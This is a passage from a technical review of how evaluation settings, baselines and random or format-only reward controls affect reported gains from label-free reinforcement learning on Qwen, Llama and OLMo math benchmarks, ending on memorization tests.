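The largest effect comes from the prompt template, the fixed text that a test program puts around each question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same MATH-500 questions in several forms and took one greedy answer to each. The model scored 0.0% with the template of DeepSeek's R1 model, which describes a conversation and includes an instruction to put the reasoning and the answer between tags. It scored 50.6% with Qwen's own chat format, which includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box. It scored 69.0% with the question alone, and 61.6% with four solved examples before the question, the traditional way to prompt a base model.

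To find out why, Liu and colleagues had another model judge whether responses to 500 questions were attempts to answer. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time, while Llama and DeepSeek base models did so more often with a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers put question-and-answer pairs into the pretraining text, so that a question without a template already looks like the start of a solved problem. They also warn that an unsuitable template can severely reduce a model's performance before reinforcement learning begins. In that case, part of the gain measured after training is only a recovery of the lost performance.

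*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the template and the decoding separately. The table gives the resulting MATH-500 scores, in per cent, for the base and instruct versions of the model without further training.

| Decoding | Base, no template | Base, chat template | Instruct, no template | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 72.2 | 50.6 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
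| Average of 16 sampled answers | 68.5 | 48.8 | 81.8 | 82.0 |

The template lowers the base model's score by about 20 points, and sampling lowers it by another 2 to 4. The instruct model's four scores differ by no more than 2 points. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports that the template also makes a significant difference to the larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model.

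*Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) explains why base models' scores on reasoning tests are hard to interpret. A wrong answer can be a likely continuation of a text, as when a textbook prints one to explain the mistake. A base model's wrong answer is therefore not always a failed attempt at the right one.

Answer extraction can create a gain even when two models give the same answers. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) stored the responses of released gold-label models and their base models, then scored the same responses with different extraction programs from public code. For Qwen2.5-7B and the model trained from it, on 500 multiple-choice science questions, two programs that read only boxed answers gave a gain of 30.6 points. A program that also accepts letters in the running text gave a gain of 1.0 point, and one that looks for a line starting with "Answer:" gave a loss of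 1.8 points.

Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics disappeared when a single program accepted both boxed and unboxed answers. For one 32-billion-parameter pair, only 2% disappeared. These results call for caution about the GPQA scores in label-free papers, since GPQA is also a multiple-choice test. They are less of a worry for MATH-500 and GSM8K, where Lyu found a box in 96% to 97% of the responses with a readable answer, both before and after training, and programs that look for the box reported almost no spurious gain. That percentage excludes responses in which the model never stated an answer, so some of the gain could still come from the model learning to finish its responses.

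A low output limit can reduce a model's score, because a truncated solution usually has no final answer to grade. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which writes long solutions, scored 52.2% on MATH-500 with a limit of about 3,000 tokens and 77.4% with about 8,000, in results that Zuo and colleagues quote from Liu and colleagues. Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and measured 84.9%, though the tests also differed in other ways. A low limit therefore favours training that shortens responses, and TTRL shortened them on the easy problems of MATH-500. The limit probably explains little of the disagreement over Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because the teams used similar limits of 3,000 to 4,096 tokens.

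Hochlehnert and colleagues measured several other settings on nine models that had already had reasoning training:

| Setting | What they varied | Largest effect on a score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| top_p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
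| Testing software | Two programs, on two models | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

Part of each figure is sampling error. With ten seeds per setting, chance alone would spread eleven AIME averages over about 5 points, so a range of 15 points is mostly a real effect of temperature. The evidence for a software effect is weaker, because one model scored 26.6% with both programs and the other scored 22.2% and 17.7%, with only three seeds each.

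No single setting is fair to every model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that leaving out the template lowered the scores of instruction-tuned models, the opposite of what happens with Qwen base models. They recommend tuning the temperature and top_p for each model and then keeping them fixed across tests.

### One base model from paper to paper

Zuo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 46.7% on MATH-500 before training. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of rewards that carry little or no information about correctness, reports about 49%. *SimpleRL-Zoo* and *Absolute Zero*, two 2025 papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, report much higher scores of 63.6% and 64.8%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues got 64.3% in their re-test.

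The 46.7% was probably measured correctly, but with a prompt that suits the base model badly. It is close to the 48.8% that Wu and colleagues got from sampled answers with Qwen's chat template. For greedy decoding, Zuo and colleagues took their starting score of 50.6% from Liu and colleagues, who had measured it with the same template.

TTRL brought the model to 83.4% on MATH-500 and 40.2% on AIME 2024. How large an improvement this is depends on the baseline.

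| Baseline | MATH-500 | TTRL's gain | AIME 2024 | TTRL's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, tested by Zuo and colleagues | 46.7 | 36.7 | 12.9 | 27.3 |
| Base model, re-tested by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 64.3 | 19.1 | 20.7 | 19.5 |
| Base model without a template, sampled by Wu and colleagues | 68.5 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Instruct model, re-tested by Hochlehnert and colleagues | 82.9 | 0.5 | 15.7 | 24.5 |

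On MATH-500, the gain falls by almost half against the re-tested base model and nearly disappears against the instruct model. On AIME 2024, it shrinks but stays large, at 19.5 points or about six problems. The re-tested AIME scores are averages over ten seeds with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so sampling error in the baseline can't explain a gain of that size on these 30 questions, though the model had trained on those questions.

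The instruct model is also the weaker of the two re-tested baselines on AIME, so comparing against it isn't necessarily the strictest test. One published AIME score for the base model is a misprint. Liu and colleagues' table lists 0.2% for greedy decoding without a template, but the five-test average beside it is correct only if the score is 20%.

The AMC scores can't be compared directly because the teams used different sets of problems. The greedy AMC scores in the TTRL paper correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 83, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues used the 40-problem version, on which they measured 56.2% for the base model and 67.0% for the instruct model. The differences between these scores and TTRL's 68.1%, 11.9 and 1.1 points, are therefore not reliable measures of the gain from TTRL.

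Wu and colleagues tested both untrained models on the 83 AMC problems. With sampled answers, the base model scored 49.5% without a template and the instruct model scored 50.5% with one. TTRL's score is 18.6 points above the base model's and 17.6 above the instruct model's, compared with 32.5 above its own baseline. TTRL therefore ends well ahead of the instruct model on AMC, but only equals it on MATH-500.

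### A standardized re-test

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested base, instruct and trained versions of several models with the same software package and type of hardware. They used ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for the other tests. The table shows their results for two Qwen models, with the standard deviation across seeds after each score.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | AMC, 40 problems | Minerva |
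|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | | | | | |
| Base | 51.7 ± 5.5 | 11.3 ± 3.6 | 26.0 ± 0.6 | 44.0 ± 4.9 | 11.3 ± 2.2 |
| Oat-Zero | 73.5 ± 1.7 | 16.0 ± 3.2 | 37.2 ± 1.3 | 52.5 ± 2.9 | 26.3 ± 0.8 |
| Instruct | 74.7 ± 0.5 | 12.0 ± 1.7 | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 54.8 ± 5.3 | 26.7 ± 1.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | | | |
| Base | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 29.0 ± 0.5 | 56.2 ± 5.7 | 17.3 ± 1.9 |
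| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 ± 1.8 | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 39.3 ± 0.6 | 62.2 ± 3.6 | 30.1 ± 2.8 |
| LIMR | 76.5 ± 0.4 | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 39.3 ± 0.9 | 62.2 ± 3.4 | 34.9 ± 1.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4 ± 0.3 | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 43.8 ± 1.1 | 66.2 ± 3.6 | 34.4 ± 1.4 |
| Instruct | 82.9 ± 0.1 | 15.7 ± 3.9 | 41.3 ± 0.9 | 67.0 ± 3.9 | 35.0 ± 0.6 |

Oat-Zero, SimpleRL-Zoo and LIMR all used gold labels, so the table does not test label-free training. Only its base and instruct model scores are relevant to label-free methods.

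Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning does improve these base models, but less than Qwen's own instruction tuning does. This holds on MATH-500 at both model sizes, but not on AIME 2024 at 7B, where LIMR and Oat-Zero beat the instruct model by 15 and 12 points. Their advantage did not carry over to AIME 2025, though Oat-Zero also beats the instruct model on OlympiadBench.

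The smaller base model's starting score on MATH-500 has a standard deviation of 5.5 points across three runs. If answers are independent, sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of at most 2.2 points on a 500-problem test. Something else probably differed between the runs, so the smaller model's 51.7% is a less reliable baseline than the larger model's 64.3%.

### The critique of seven papers

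In late May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*. They examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, three papers on confidence rewards and one on training with a single example. For each paper, they compared the starting model's reported score with the score in Qwen's official releases or in the re-test by Hochlehnert and colleagues, which Prabhu co-wrote.

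They found that most of the papers reported starting scores well below these reference figures. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored lower than the reference figure for the untrained one, so changing only the prompt and the generation settings could have achieved as much as the training. They suspected that the low scores came from unsuitable formats, poor answer parsing, non-recommended temperatures, differing output limits and a lack of worked examples.

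Some of the official Qwen scores come from prompts with worked examples, while some of the trained models answered without any. Chandak and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should still beat worked examples, which require no training. That is a reasonable minimum standard, but a trained model that falls short of it may still have improved under the prompt used to test it.

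*Spurious Rewards* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains 28.8 points on MATH-500 when trained with gold labels and 26.5 with a majority-vote reward. From a start of about 49%, the two models end near 78% and 75.5%. Measured against the higher score of the re-tested base model, the gains are about 13.5 and 11 points, less than half of those reported. The 2.3-point difference between the two rewards stays the same because the two models share a baseline.

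A commenter on the essay objected that the comparison might not be fair. The base model scored about 15 points higher in the re-test than in *Spurious Rewards*, but a better test set-up might also raise the trained model's score by 15 points, leaving the gain unchanged. Checking this requires running both models through the same set-up. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers' trained models had not been released. They asked researchers to publish model checkpoints and individual responses in future. The commenter eventually took the essay to show that the papers' evidence was insufficient, rather than that their results were wrong.

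The commenter also pointed out that Qwen's own report gives the base model only 55.4% on MATH with four worked examples, which makes 49% look less strange. The reply correctly noted that this figure covers the full MATH test, not the 500-problem subset. But the subset is a random sample, so its score should be within about 4 points of the full test's. Most of the 9-point gap between 55.4% and 64.3% must come from something else, so even the official figures don't establish a single correct baseline.

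Oat-Zero allows a partial answer to the objection, because both its developers (Liu and colleagues) and Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the trained models. All scores below are for MATH-500, and the developers' base scores are those measured with Qwen's chat template.

| Model | Developers' test | Gain | Re-test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oat-Zero-1.5B | 33.0 → 74.2 | 41.2 | 51.7 → 73.5 | 21.8 |
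| Oat-Zero-7B | 50.6 → 80.0 | 29.4 | 64.3 → 79.4 | 15.1 |

Re-testing with the better set-up raised the base models' scores by 19 and 14 points but left the trained models' scores within a point of the originals, so about half the measured gain from training disappeared. Label-free training from the same base models and template may well follow the same pattern, but results from two models trained with gold labels can't establish that.

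Trained models from *Spurious Rewards* later became available. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) uses one with 7 billion parameters to study memorisation, and *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) includes one with 1.5 billion parameters in its comparison. Neither paper addresses the dispute over majority-vote and confidence rewards. Nobody appears to have re-tested released models from those methods under standardized conditions, and the criticised teams do not appear to have published a detailed reply.

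Without such a re-test, the best available check is to compare the published final scores with the re-tested scores of the starting models, as the next table does for MATH-500. The final scores come from each paper's own set-up, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Method | Starting model | Paper's own scores | Gain in the paper | Gain over re-tested base | Gain over re-tested instruct |
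|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.7 → 73.0 | 40.3 | 21.3 | −1.7 |
| TTRL | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 → 80.5 | 20.0 | 15.9 | 3.4 |
| JURY-RL | Qwen2.5-7B | 49.2 → 75.7 | 26.5 | 11.1 | −1.4 |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 → 75.0 | 11.4 | 10.4 | −2.1 |
| Intuitor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 → 53.0 | 44.0 | 49.7 | −4.5 |

JURY-RL reports a gain on Qwen2.5-7B more than twice as large as Intuitor's, but the two trained models' final scores are less than a point apart. Nearly all of the difference in gains comes from the starting scores. Intuitor's starting score for this model is within a point of the re-test, so the charge of an understated baseline doesn't apply to that result.

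The last row shows that even a standardized score can be too low to be useful. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3% for the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model, even lower than the Intuitor paper's figure, and 57.5% for the instruct version. A model trained only to predict the next token may well lack much of what the instruct model can do, but a score of 3.3% reflects the prompt more than the model's mathematical ability.

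Results that start from instruct models hold up better. The four Qwen instruct models in the RENT paper began within 3 points of their re-tested MATH-500 scores and finished 2 to 6 points above them. TTRL's starting score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 48.6%, is higher than all four scores that Wu and colleagues measured for the same model (38.2% to 43.6%), so a low baseline is unlikely to explain TTRL's 15-point gain on Llama. However, these models were trained on the test questions, and a correct baseline does not adjust for that.

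### Choosing a baseline

The right baseline for measuring the effect of training is the same model with the same prompt. If everything else stays fixed, the difference in score comes from training, including any effect on format and length. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 36.7 points is a fair measure of that effect, but describing the whole gain as better reasoning is misleading.

For someone deciding whether to train at all, the relevant comparison is with the best-prompted base model, because changing the prompt takes almost no effort. By that comparison, TTRL gains about 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, using Wu and colleagues' base-model scores without a template and comparing greedy with greedy and sampled with sampled. Wu and colleagues suspect that the high score without a template partly reflects memorised problems. If so, it overstates how well the base model would do on new problems, and the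 gain over it may understate the improvement.

Searching for the best prompt or temperature also introduces a bias. Trying eleven temperatures on AIME and keeping the best average will overstate the model's score by about 2.5 points through luck alone, assuming ten seeds each and no real difference between temperatures. The trained model should get the same search, and researchers should choose the settings for both models on separate problems. Otherwise, they are using the test's answers to tune the baseline for a method meant to work without answers.

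Comparing with the instruct model tests whether label-free training can replace the developer's further training or add to it. Zuo and colleagues list 3.1 million labelled examples for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and none for TTRL, so a tie on MATH-500 is a respectable result, even allowing for TTRL's practice on the test questions. But someone who can already download the instruct model gains nothing on MATH-500 from training the base model this way. Researchers have to start from the instruct model, as in RENT, to find out whether label-free training adds anything to the developer's training.

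Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, made a more demanding comparison by giving every model the same extra training before the test. They first trained each model on one labelled example to teach it the task format, then trained it on the benchmark's questions with the majority-vote reward. The models were Qwen2.5-Math base models and versions that other teams had trained further, mostly with labelled data. In the original papers, the further-trained 7B models led the base model by an average of 27 points. After the extra training, the lead almost disappeared, except for models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions.

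The result doesn't seem to come from memorising the test questions, at least on MATH-500. When Wang and Heckel trained models on half of the questions, the models did almost equally well on both halves. Their experiment is also better evidence than TTRL's own transfer test that gains from majority voting carry over to similar new problems, because it covers several models and uses training and test questions from the same source.

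Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that the base model can catch up using almost no labels. The equal final scores could mean that the earlier gains came only from learning the format. They could also mean that the majority-vote stage, which is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, taught the base model whatever the gold-label models had learned before.

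## Control experiments with random and format-only rewards

A good baseline shows how much training raised a score, but not which part of the training raised it. A model trained on its own majority votes may learn to finish its solutions, put answers where the grading program can read them, or favour one way of solving problems. To separate these effects from that of the votes, researchers repeat the training with a reward that contains no information about correctness. A gain that also appears in this control run can't be credited to the votes.

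The usual controls are a random reward, which is a coin toss for each solution, and a format-only reward, which is 1 for any solution with an answer in the expected form. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, use a standard measure of how informative such a reward is:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers that get 1) − (share of correct answers that get 0)

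Gold labels with perfect grading have a J of 1, and a fair coin has a J of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The average learning signal is proportional to J, so theory predicts that a model trained on a random reward will drift in no particular direction. In one surveyed study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, but it learned nothing when they were reversed for half.

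### Five rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B

In the best-known control experiment, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 solutions per problem and no problems from the test. Only the reward changed between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| Reward | A solution gets 1 if | Gain in points | Share of the gold-label gain |
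|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | its answer is correct | 29.1 | 100% |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 | 93% |
| Incorrect labels | its answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | a coin toss says so | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | it contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 | 47% |

These figures are from June 2025. The 28.8 and 26.5 points mentioned above for gold labels and majority votes come from an earlier preprint. Chandak and colleagues quote somewhat different gains from that preprint for incorrect labels (24.6) and format (16.4). The random-reward gain was 21.4 in both versions. Shao and colleagues kept that figure and the 29.1 for gold labels in their February 2026 revision.

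Only the random reward carries no information about correctness. A format reward favours correct solutions to some extent, because a solution without a readable answer always counts as wrong. Before training, 78.9% of the model's responses had a readable answer and 49.4% were correct, so about 58% of the wrong responses would have earned the format reward. J is therefore 0.42 at the start, and it falls to 0 once every response has a box. Rewarding incorrect labels may also provide information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these labels are close to the right answer, and that the model must state a readable answer to match any label. The incorrect-label reward isn't label-free either, because the researchers needed the answer key to find the problems on which the vote was wrong.

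Training with random rewards raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for gold labels. On AIME 2025, which was written after the model's release, training with rewards other than gold labels changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This raises the question of whether the older problems were already in the model's training data.

Much of the gain from random rewards on MATH-500 can be reproduced without training. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin before each question, the untrained model scored 68.8%, two percentage points below its score after training with random rewards. Not every random text had this effect, but the result shows that the model could do much better than its score with the ordinary prompt suggested.

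### The gap between votes and coin tosses

The majority-vote model finished 5.7 points above the random-reward model, or 5.1 points in the earlier preprint. The experiment doesn't support attributing exactly 5.7 points of the majority-vote model's gain to the votes and the other 21.4 to side effects.

Part of the gap could be chance. With one answer per problem, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the gap is about two standard errors, without accounting for variation between training runs. In the CircuitLens study, gold-label runs of the same model had a standard deviation of up to 3.9 points on MATH-500. If the runs here varied by that much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 5.5 points.

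The gap also depends on when training stops. At step 150, halfway through training, the majority-vote model scored 76.4% and the random-reward model 65.0%, a difference of 11.4 points. Random rewards work more slowly, so stopping there would have doubled the measured advantage of majority voting.

Subtracting the random-reward gain from the majority-vote gain also assumes that both runs had the same side effects, which they did not. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions, although it cannot run it. The share of responses containing Python code was 65% before training. At step 150 it was 82% with random rewards, 72% with majority votes and 47% with gold labels.

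A 27-point gain on this model and test is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the votes, since random rewards in the control produced a gain 79% as large.

Other model families behaved more as theory predicts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% on MATH-500 and gained about 7 points with either gold labels or majority votes, while uninformative rewards lowered its score by as much as 11.5 points. The votes evidently mattered for this model, but their measured gain is still about 7 points, and the loss under a control shouldn't be added to it. OLMo2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points with gold labels. No other reward raised its score by more than half a point, so label-free training failed on this model, as did the controls.

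Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL's published code on ten models and found that it often brought no gain outside the Qwen family. This conflicts with the results of Zuo and colleagues, whose five non-Qwen models all improved on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues used TTRL's original settings without tuning them for the new models, which may explain some of the failures.

### RENT's own controls

Prabhudesai and colleagues ran both controls for their low-entropy reward on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

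| Test | Before training | Format reward | Random reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.6 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| AMC | 42.3 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 51.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 27.0 |
| GPQA | 31.1 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 36.5 |
| Average | 50.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 57.7 |

RENT raised the average by 7.5 points, while the random-reward and format-only controls each raised it by about 2.5, so about a third of RENT's gain appears without any confidence signal. The two controls differ by at most 0.4 points on any test. Their gains probably have the same cause, which can't be the format reward because the random-reward run didn't use it.

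RENT's 4.9-point lead over the random reward is evidence that rewarding confidence contributes to the gain. Nearly half of that lead comes from AIME, whose 30 questions the model had trained on. Without AIME, the lead is 3.3 points. In the same comparison, TTRL gained 5.6 points and Intuitor 5.2, so the random reward produced about half as much improvement as those methods.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is one of the more favourable cases for RENT. Prabhudesai and colleagues ran the format control on all six of their instruct models. The gains below are each model's average over the five tests.

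| Instruct model | RENT's gain in points | Format reward's gain | Format gain as a share of RENT's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.4 | 1.8 | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.3 | 1.6 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 4.5 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.5 | 2.5 | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.1 | 4.6 | 65% |

Across the six models, rewarding format alone gives about half the gain that RENT does. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, half of the format gain comes from GPQA, where the format reward raised the score from 22.5% to 34.0%. The starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

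The format reward beat RENT on five of the 30 combinations of model and test, each time by less than one point: GSM8K for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, AIME for Llama-3.1-8B, and GPQA for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that neither reward can do much on a test that is very easy or far too hard for the model, and they conclude from the remaining results that RENT improves reasoning. The controls support the more modest claim that RENT usually does better than a format reward alone. The format reward doesn't control for other changes, such as less repetition. The random reward might, but it was included in the comparison for only one model.

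### How a coin toss can change a model

Prabhudesai and colleagues guess that random rewards work because updates from correct solutions add up while those from incorrect ones cancel out. Shao and colleagues point out that a similar explanation is flawed because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so about as many solutions get a negative advantage as a positive one. If most of the rewarded solutions are correct, most of the penalised ones are too.

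The researchers' own explanation starts from habits the model already has. Before training, 60.9% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses with Python code were correct, compared with 28.0% of those without. (One of the paper's tables gives 35.0% for the latter, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score.) The model might therefore score higher just by using code more often. Under random rewards, the share of responses with code eventually reached 95.6%. This comparison alone doesn't prove that code helps, because the model might also tend to use code less on harder problems.

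To test that, Shao and colleagues forced every response to begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. This raised the untrained model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 8.2%. Code does not fully explain the gains, even for Qwen. A reward for avoiding repetition also improved the Qwen mathematics models, and training on incorrect labels raised the MATH-500 score just as much when solutions with code got no reward.

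Shao and colleagues attribute the strengthening of a habit under random rewards to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO against large changes. Their program updated the model eight times on each batch of solutions, so after the first update the model differed slightly from the one that had written them. Clipping depends on r, a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. In their settings, GRPO ignores a token with a positive advantage once r exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage once r falls below 0.8.

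While the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2, random pushes up and down cancel on average. Above 1.2 only the downward pushes count, and below 0.8 only the upward ones, so clipping tends to return the token to its old probability. However, the upper limit cannot hold back a token that started at 0.85, because its probability would have to exceed 1 to reach that limit. A token that started at 0.02 reaches it at only 0.024, and clipping then tends to push it back down.

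A choice between two equally good actions shows the resulting bias. Suppose a model picks A with probability 90% and B with 10%, and random updates shift the log-odds of B, log(p/(1 − p)), by 0.22 in either direction. B's probability then becomes 12.2% or 8.2%. The clipping limits for B are 12% and 8%, so clipping counteracts the rise but not the fall. The limits for A are 72% and 108%, which neither shift reaches. Over many rounds, B tends to become less likely even though it is as good as A. If both actions started at 50%, the limits would be equally far away in both directions and the bias would vanish.

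In a 2025 note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues ran a two-action experiment of this kind. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, a basic algorithm without clipping, did not. They had earlier trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH problems. RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true average learning signal, raised the score with gold labels and left it flat with random rewards. GRPO with random rewards raised the score under one training seed and lowered it under another.

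The seed-dependence conflicts with Shao and colleagues' finding that GRPO with clipping improved the model consistently. When they turned clipping off, the average gain disappeared, but two of their three ways of doing so also cut the number of updates to an eighth. The third, which removed clipping from the loss, produced erratic runs, a few of which still reached high accuracy. A single successful run with random rewards therefore doesn't show that clipping caused the success.

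### Disputes over clipping and entropy

Strengthening whatever is already likely lowers the entropy of a model's output, making it less varied. RENT rewards low entropy directly. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen, Li and colleagues argue against lower entropy as the shared explanation for both results. They derive an upper bound on the clipping correction and conclude that the correction is too small to serve as a learning signal under random rewards. Clipping lowers entropy in their analysis, but their experiments show that lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee a better score.

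They also report gains from random rewards in the Llama and QwQ families, so the effect isn't confined to Qwen's mathematics models. They suggest instead that random rewards harm a model when they reinforce wrong solutions. A more accurate model produces fewer wrong solutions, so it is harmed less and is more likely to improve.

Shao and colleagues still disagree. Their 2025 abstract left the mechanism to future work, but their February 2026 revision names clipping as the explanation. Both teams nevertheless find that clipping concentrates probability on outputs the model was already likely to produce. Whether this improves accuracy depends on how well the model's usual method works. OLMo2-7B-SFT writes code in 98% of its responses, but only 21% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the rest, so reinforcing its use of code should lower its accuracy.

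If a random reward with clipping lowers entropy, as RENT's confidence reward does, then RENT's random-reward control includes a weak form of the treatment being tested. Subtracting the control's gain could then understate how much the confidence reward contributes.

Other papers, including *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, attribute the gains to memorised test answers, and Wu and colleagues found no lasting benefit from random rewards on newly generated problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did find gains on synthetic arithmetic problems, so memorised answers can't be the only cause. They propose using random-reward training to probe what a model could learn to do with little help.

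These experiments mainly use OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released copies saved at many points during its original training. Early copies hardly improved even with gold labels. Later ones improved with gold labels but little with random rewards. For copies saved after the start of mid-training, a stage with more curated and task-focused text, some random-reward runs also produced large gains. Copies with the same low starting score could improve by very different amounts; two that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best gold-label runs.

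To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its solutions' quality, Mao and colleagues trained two copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Source of the solutions | Model trained | Score before | Mean gain in points | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
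| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later copy gained more from identical data. Chen and colleagues' explanation doesn't predict this, because the number of wrong solutions rewarded by chance was the same for both copies. But a single run produced most of the average gain in the second row. It gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each on average. The last row is stronger evidence, because the 15 runs other than its best gained nearly 12 points on average.

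In another experiment, the model trained on random tokens in place of questions. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but no score exceeded 23% without it. The prompt evidently supplied something that the reward didn't, such as a cue to start reasoning and end with a number.

Mao and colleagues say they are probing the highest expected score a model can reach within a fixed training budget, but many of their most striking numbers are the best of 16 or 32 runs. Picking the best run requires an answer key, and its score shows a possible outcome rather than a typical one. The average over runs is therefore the relevant control for label-free training.

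### Controls for a label-free study

The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends uninformative rewards as a standard control, along with tests on several model families. A random-reward run should use the same problems, algorithm, prompt and number of steps as the label-free run, and several training seeds, because a single run can raise or lower scores. A format-only run shows how much of the gain comes from readable answers.

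An even closer control would shuffle the label-free rewards among the solutions to each problem. In the earlier example with eight solutions, five would still get a reward of 1, but chance would decide which five. This keeps the distribution of rewards and removes their connection to the answers. Shuffling also works for confidence rewards, which are continuous and so poorly matched by a coin toss. Repeating the comparison with an algorithm such as RLOO would help separate the effect of the reward from that of clipping.

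A convincing study would include a Qwen mathematics model, because uninformative rewards are most likely to work there, and at least one Llama and one OLMo model, where they have mostly failed. OLMo is also useful because its training data are public. Model family only roughly predicts the results, though, since even copies of a single OLMo model differed. *Mirage or Method?* finds that surprising results such as gains from spurious rewards depend on how well the starting model already fits the task, as measured by pass@k. Researchers can measure this before training and include some models that rarely find the right answer even in many attempts. They should also include instruct models. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen's instruct models barely improved with any reward, including gold labels, so raising their scores is a harder test for a label-free method.

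## Tests on problems the model cannot have seen

Most of the gains described so far come from tests that were on the web before the models existed. The problems in MATH-500 were published in 2021, and Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024. If a model's earlier training data included a test problem and its answer, a higher score after label-free training may mean only that the model recalls the answer more often.

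Training on majority votes can strengthen a model's recall of memorized answers, even without an answer key. If a model has memorized an answer but gives it in only five of eight attempts, this training can make it give that answer in all eight. This raises the score without making the model better at other problems.

### Completing a problem from its beginning

Wu and colleagues wanted to know why random and incorrect rewards raise Qwen's scores on MATH-500 but not Llama's. They considered whether Qwen had memorized the test problems or was so good at mathematics that even a noisy reward helped. To test for memorization, they gave the model the first 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem's text and let it continue with greedy decoding and no chat template. They counted how often the continuation matched the missing text exactly and how often it contained the right answer.

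One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given the question only up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

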